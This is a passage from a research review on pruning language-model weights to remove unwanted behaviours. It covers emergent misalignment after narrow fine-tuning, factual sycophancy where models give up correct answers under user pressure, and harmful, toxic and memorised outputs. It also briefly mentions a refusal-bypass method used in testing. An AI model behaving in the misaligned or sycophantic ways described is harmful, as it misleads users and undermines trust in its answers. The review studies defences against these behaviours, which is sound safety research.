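| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads, matched to the selected heads by layer. Replacing the top five heads left slightly more answers coherent, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Copying their outputs from one model into another preserved 59 to 119 per cent of their usual effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured.

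These results are the closest to structured pruning, and they suggest that a few whole units can have a large effect. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. Restoring a head's original output is also less destructive than deleting the head, which would remove any useful function it had before fine-tuning.

### How dependable the effect is

Results on emergent misalignment vary widely with the model and the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly in families with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Haseeb and Tahir produced it easily with three billion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate was well under 1 per cent. Fine-tuning data probably explains part of the difference. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure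 code because, in the model families they used, it had caused the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. When Rao and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on good financial advice, about 40 examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even after another round of training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A score computed on the bad answers might similarly pick out weights that control length or style, although B-TAP's success across different kinds of advice makes it less likely that the score picks out only those weights.

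Stopping fine-tuning early is a simpler way to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance. Unlike pruning, this needs no examples of the bad behaviour and deletes no part of the model, but it only helps when the person doing the fine-tuning wants to avoid misalignment.

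*BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead identifies internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six kinds of training data, with no loss on the intended task. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. It could likewise return through a pruned model's remaining weights, so the pruned model's resistance may also depend on how long the later training lasts.

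## When a behaviour shares parameters with useful abilities

Deleting the weights that B-TAP selected for harmful answers left most other abilities largely intact. When researchers applied B-TAP to factual recall and sycophancy, it again found weights that the target behaviour depended on, but deleting them also weakened another ability.

### Factual recall

Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP can cleanly remove any ability by trying it on factual recall. Each of their three main models answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers scored the weights on those answers and pruned as usual. They repeated this with settings from light to heavy pruning, each time measuring factual accuracy and harmfulness, using one method to bypass refusal.

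Pruning for harmful answers cut harmfulness steeply before factual accuracy fell much. Pruning for factual recall reduced both together, roughly in a straight line, in all three models. Orgad and colleagues conclude that whether an ability can be removed cleanly depends on the ability as well as the method. They suggest factual recall relies on general language processing that many other behaviours also use.

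Harmfulness was the only other ability they measured here, and it is an awkward choice because it depends on factual knowledge. Instructions for making a poison are useless without facts about poisons, so a model that had lost its facts would score lower on harmfulness even if everything else still worked. The dependence is mostly one-way, because a model can name a capital city without being able to write malware. Measuring grammar or arithmetic would have been a better test of how far the damage spread.

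### Pruning for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues studied factual sycophancy, where a model abandons an answer it would otherwise get right because the user seems to believe something else. They suspected that it is part of a broader tendency to revise answers based on information in the prompt. Results from commercial models were consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion on 21 per cent of questions and a reliable source's on 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also missed more corrections by adopting fewer suggestions.

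Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were pruned to test whether the two behaviours share weights. The target data for each model were 512 multiple-choice questions on which it had given in to a user who endorsed a wrong answer or doubted the right one. The preservation data were 512 examples, half general instructions and half factual questions with no opinion attached. Neither set included correct suggestions or claims from other sources.

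They protected the top 0.005 per cent of weights in each matrix, converted the signed scores of the rest to percentile ranks within the matrix, and deleted the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the model. Percentile ranks make scores comparable across matrices, but deleting by rank also removes about the same tiny share of weights from every matrix. In Llama, that is about eight weights from each of the largest matrices and one or none from the smallest. If sycophancy depends mainly on a few layers, many of the deletions fall in other layers.

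The table shows how often the models gave in to the user, as a percentage of questions they had answered correctly.

| Test | Llama, intact | Llama, pruned | Qwen, intact | Qwen, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Unseen dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 54.7 | 33.6 |
| Unseen dataset, user hopes for a particular answer | 65.8 | 45.2 | 82.6 | 56.4 |
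| New questions, user objects after the model answers | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| New questions, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Pruning reduced sycophancy by roughly 30 to 60 per cent in these tests, which included kinds of pressure that were not in the target data. Deleting 1,000 random weights, matched to the pruned ones by matrix and size, changed the rates by at most half a percentage point.

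General abilities changed little after pruning. Across 12 benchmarks, no score fell by more than 3.7 points in either model, and several rose. On Llama, a system prompt telling the model to check claims before agreeing worked better than pruning in the first test, cutting the rate to 21.8 per cent, but it also cut TriviaQA accuracy from 62.4 to 37.2 per cent. On Qwen, the prompt lowered the rate only from 51.3 to 48.3 per cent in that test. It did much better on the unseen dataset when the user hoped for a particular answer, cutting the rate from 82.6 to 53.6 per cent, slightly below the pruned model's 56.4.

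### The ability that the benchmarks missed

Shapira and colleagues then tested the pruned models on claims from experts, textbooks and other sources described as reliable. They measured how far each claim moved the log-odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all other answers. Positive values mean the model moved in the direction the claim supported.

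| Claim in the prompt | Llama, intact | Llama, pruned | Qwen, intact | Qwen, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User endorses the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
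| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's false claim by 35 per cent, but it reduced the effect of a correct answer from a reliable source by 53 per cent. By this measure, pruning reduced useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. The results were better in Qwen, where the two effects fell by 42 and 25 per cent respectively.

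The loss in Llama is large enough to change answers. If the model starts with odds of 1 to 100 on the correct answer, a shift of 6.14 raises that answer's probability to about 82 per cent, while a shift of 2.86 raises it to only about 15 per cent. In Qwen, even the reduced shift of 18.72 multiplies the odds by more than 100 million, so the reduction may often leave the final answer the same. Still, both models changed their answers less often in nearly every condition, whether the change would have helped or hurt.

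None of the 12 benchmarks tests whether a model accepts a correction, so none could have detected this. The closest were two classification tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the model had to work out from examples in the prompt. Scores on these tasks stayed about the same or rose, so the models could still learn the meanings of labels from examples. But each task had only 100 questions, and on one task the intact models scored just 42 and 35 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

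Shapira and colleagues found the loss because they already suspected a link and designed a test for it. Someone who had run only the benchmarks would have reported that pruning reduced sycophancy with almost no harm to other abilities. The preservation data also lacked examples of the model accepting corrections, so nothing protected the weights that help it do so. An obvious next experiment is to add such examples. That might preserve the useful ability, or it might protect so many of the same weights that sycophancy remains too. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the two will probably take further training.

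Pruning did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as overly positive feedback on a user's work. The deleted weights therefore seem to help the models respond to claims about an answer rather than please the user in general.

### Comparing the selected weights

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the selection picks the same weights for both behaviours. They repeated it with 512 examples of models following reliable sources, keeping the preservation data and settings the same, and counted how many of the 1,000 weights were also in the original sycophancy set.

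| Comparison with the sycophancy weights | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy again, with new samples of examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Claims from reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| False claims from reliable sources only | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| TriviaQA questions without any claims | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The first row gives a realistic upper limit on overlap, since the weights selected for the same behaviour differ somewhat when the examples change. The overlap with reliable sources is a little under half that limit. It is still far above chance, because two random sets of 1,000 weights out of about seven billion would almost never share even one.

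The TriviaQA comparison makes it unlikely that the shared weights only help the model answer factual questions. It is less useful for ruling out an effect of prompt format, because sycophancy and reliable-source prompts both name or question one option in a multiple-choice question, while TriviaQA questions are open-ended. Some shared weights might just help the model pick up on an option that the prompt mentions. The preservation data included ordinary multiple-choice questions, which should protect weights that handle the format in general, but a control that mentioned an option without making any claim about it would be stricter.

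Two behaviours can depend on each other's weights even when the sets of weights identified for them barely overlap. Orgad and colleagues found almost no overlap between the weights for harmful answers and those for TriviaQA, yet pruning for TriviaQA reduced harmful answers. This can happen if both behaviours need a signal that passes through two weights in turn. Deleting either weight stops both behaviours, but small differences in the scores could lead B-TAP to select the first weight for one behaviour and the second for the other.

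### Deleting a thousand weights at once

B-TAP scores each weight separately but deletes the 1,000 selected weights together. To first order, the predicted effect is the sum of their scores. The second-order correction adds a curvature term for each weight and a cross term for each of the 499,500 pairs. Shapira and colleagues note that two weights with small scores can have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores can be partly redundant.

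They also point out that deleting very few weights does not guarantee a small correction, because the loss may curve sharply in the weights selected. Large weights, which tend to have higher Taylor scores, add to this risk because a weight's own curvature term grows with the square of its size. Shapira and colleagues do not report how the summed scores compared with the actual rise in loss, although measuring that rise would take only one more run over the target data.

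### Would whole channels work as well?

The 1,000 deleted weights are fewer than a single row of a weight matrix contains. If each belonged to a different hidden unit in Llama 3.1 8B, deleting those units would remove about 12 million weights.

Grouping weights into channels can also change which weights the method selects. Suppose a channel has one weight with a target score of 4 and a preservation score of 0, and another with a target score of 0 and a preservation score of 6. B-TAP can delete the first weight and keep the second. A method that prunes whole channels must either delete both, which damages the useful ability, or keep both, which leaves the behaviour in place. Lin and colleagues saw this damage in backdoored classifiers, where zeroing whole channels reduced clean accuracy much more than zeroing selected weights inside them.

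An early attempt to remove abilities from language models by deleting whole units came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. Their units were hidden units in the feed-forward blocks and single features of the attention heads' outputs. They ranked each unit by

score = average absolute activation on target data ÷ average absolute activation on preservation data,

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This is not a Taylor score, because it uses no gradients.

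Researchers deleted 2 per cent of the units at a time and recomputed the scores after each step. To remove programming ability from OPT-6.7B, they used code as target data and general text as preservation data. Next-word accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20 per cent. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text, as one would expect if similar abilities share more units.

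Pruning to reduce toxic comments did less damage to general language performance. Deleting 6.5 per cent of the attention features in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent and raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.5. So deleting whole units can be fairly selective, though Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining would bring the behaviour back.

The type of unit pruned mattered in some models. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between lost code accuracy and lost general accuracy was 59.6 points when pruning hidden units and 28.4 when pruning attention features. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Deleting entire attention heads worked less well than deleting either smaller unit. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) also reduced racial bias more by pruning neurons than by pruning heads. The reduction depended heavily on context. Bias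 fell almost to zero when the test resembled the data used for selection, but by only about 40 per cent when the researchers selected neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions.

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) deletes whole rows of weight matrices. Each row computes one output feature, so it fits the definition of a channel. The method multiplies a row's weights by gradients and adds up the products, much as a gate does. But the gradients come from a second network, the Reader, trained to describe changes in a model's weights in words, so the result is not a Taylor score for the loss of the model being pruned. By contrasting gradients for different descriptions, Chen and colleagues separated two intended directions, more refusal and less refusal, better than most of the methods they compared.

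Whole attention heads can also matter for memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on/off gate for each head to switch off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training sets these gates directly, so they are not Taylor scores either, which use one gradient to predict the effect of removal. The researchers chose the heads without using any memorised text.

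In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, the model continued 473 passages word for word, down from 5,540 before pruning, and its perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random cut the count further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.8. Choosing which heads to remove therefore helped preserve language ability but was not needed to reduce memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's language performance only on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so a model that lost more than half its heads may also have lost abilities they did not measure.

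None of these studies deletes whole units from a language model using a Taylor score computed on examples of an unwanted behaviour. The calculation is already used for compression. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) uses gates to score attention heads and hidden units under two separate losses, then deletes the lowest-scoring units. An experiment could instead use one loss on sycophantic answers and another on corrections from reliable sources, then delete the units that score highest under the first loss, except those that also score high under the second. This would test whether the results for single weights also hold for channels.
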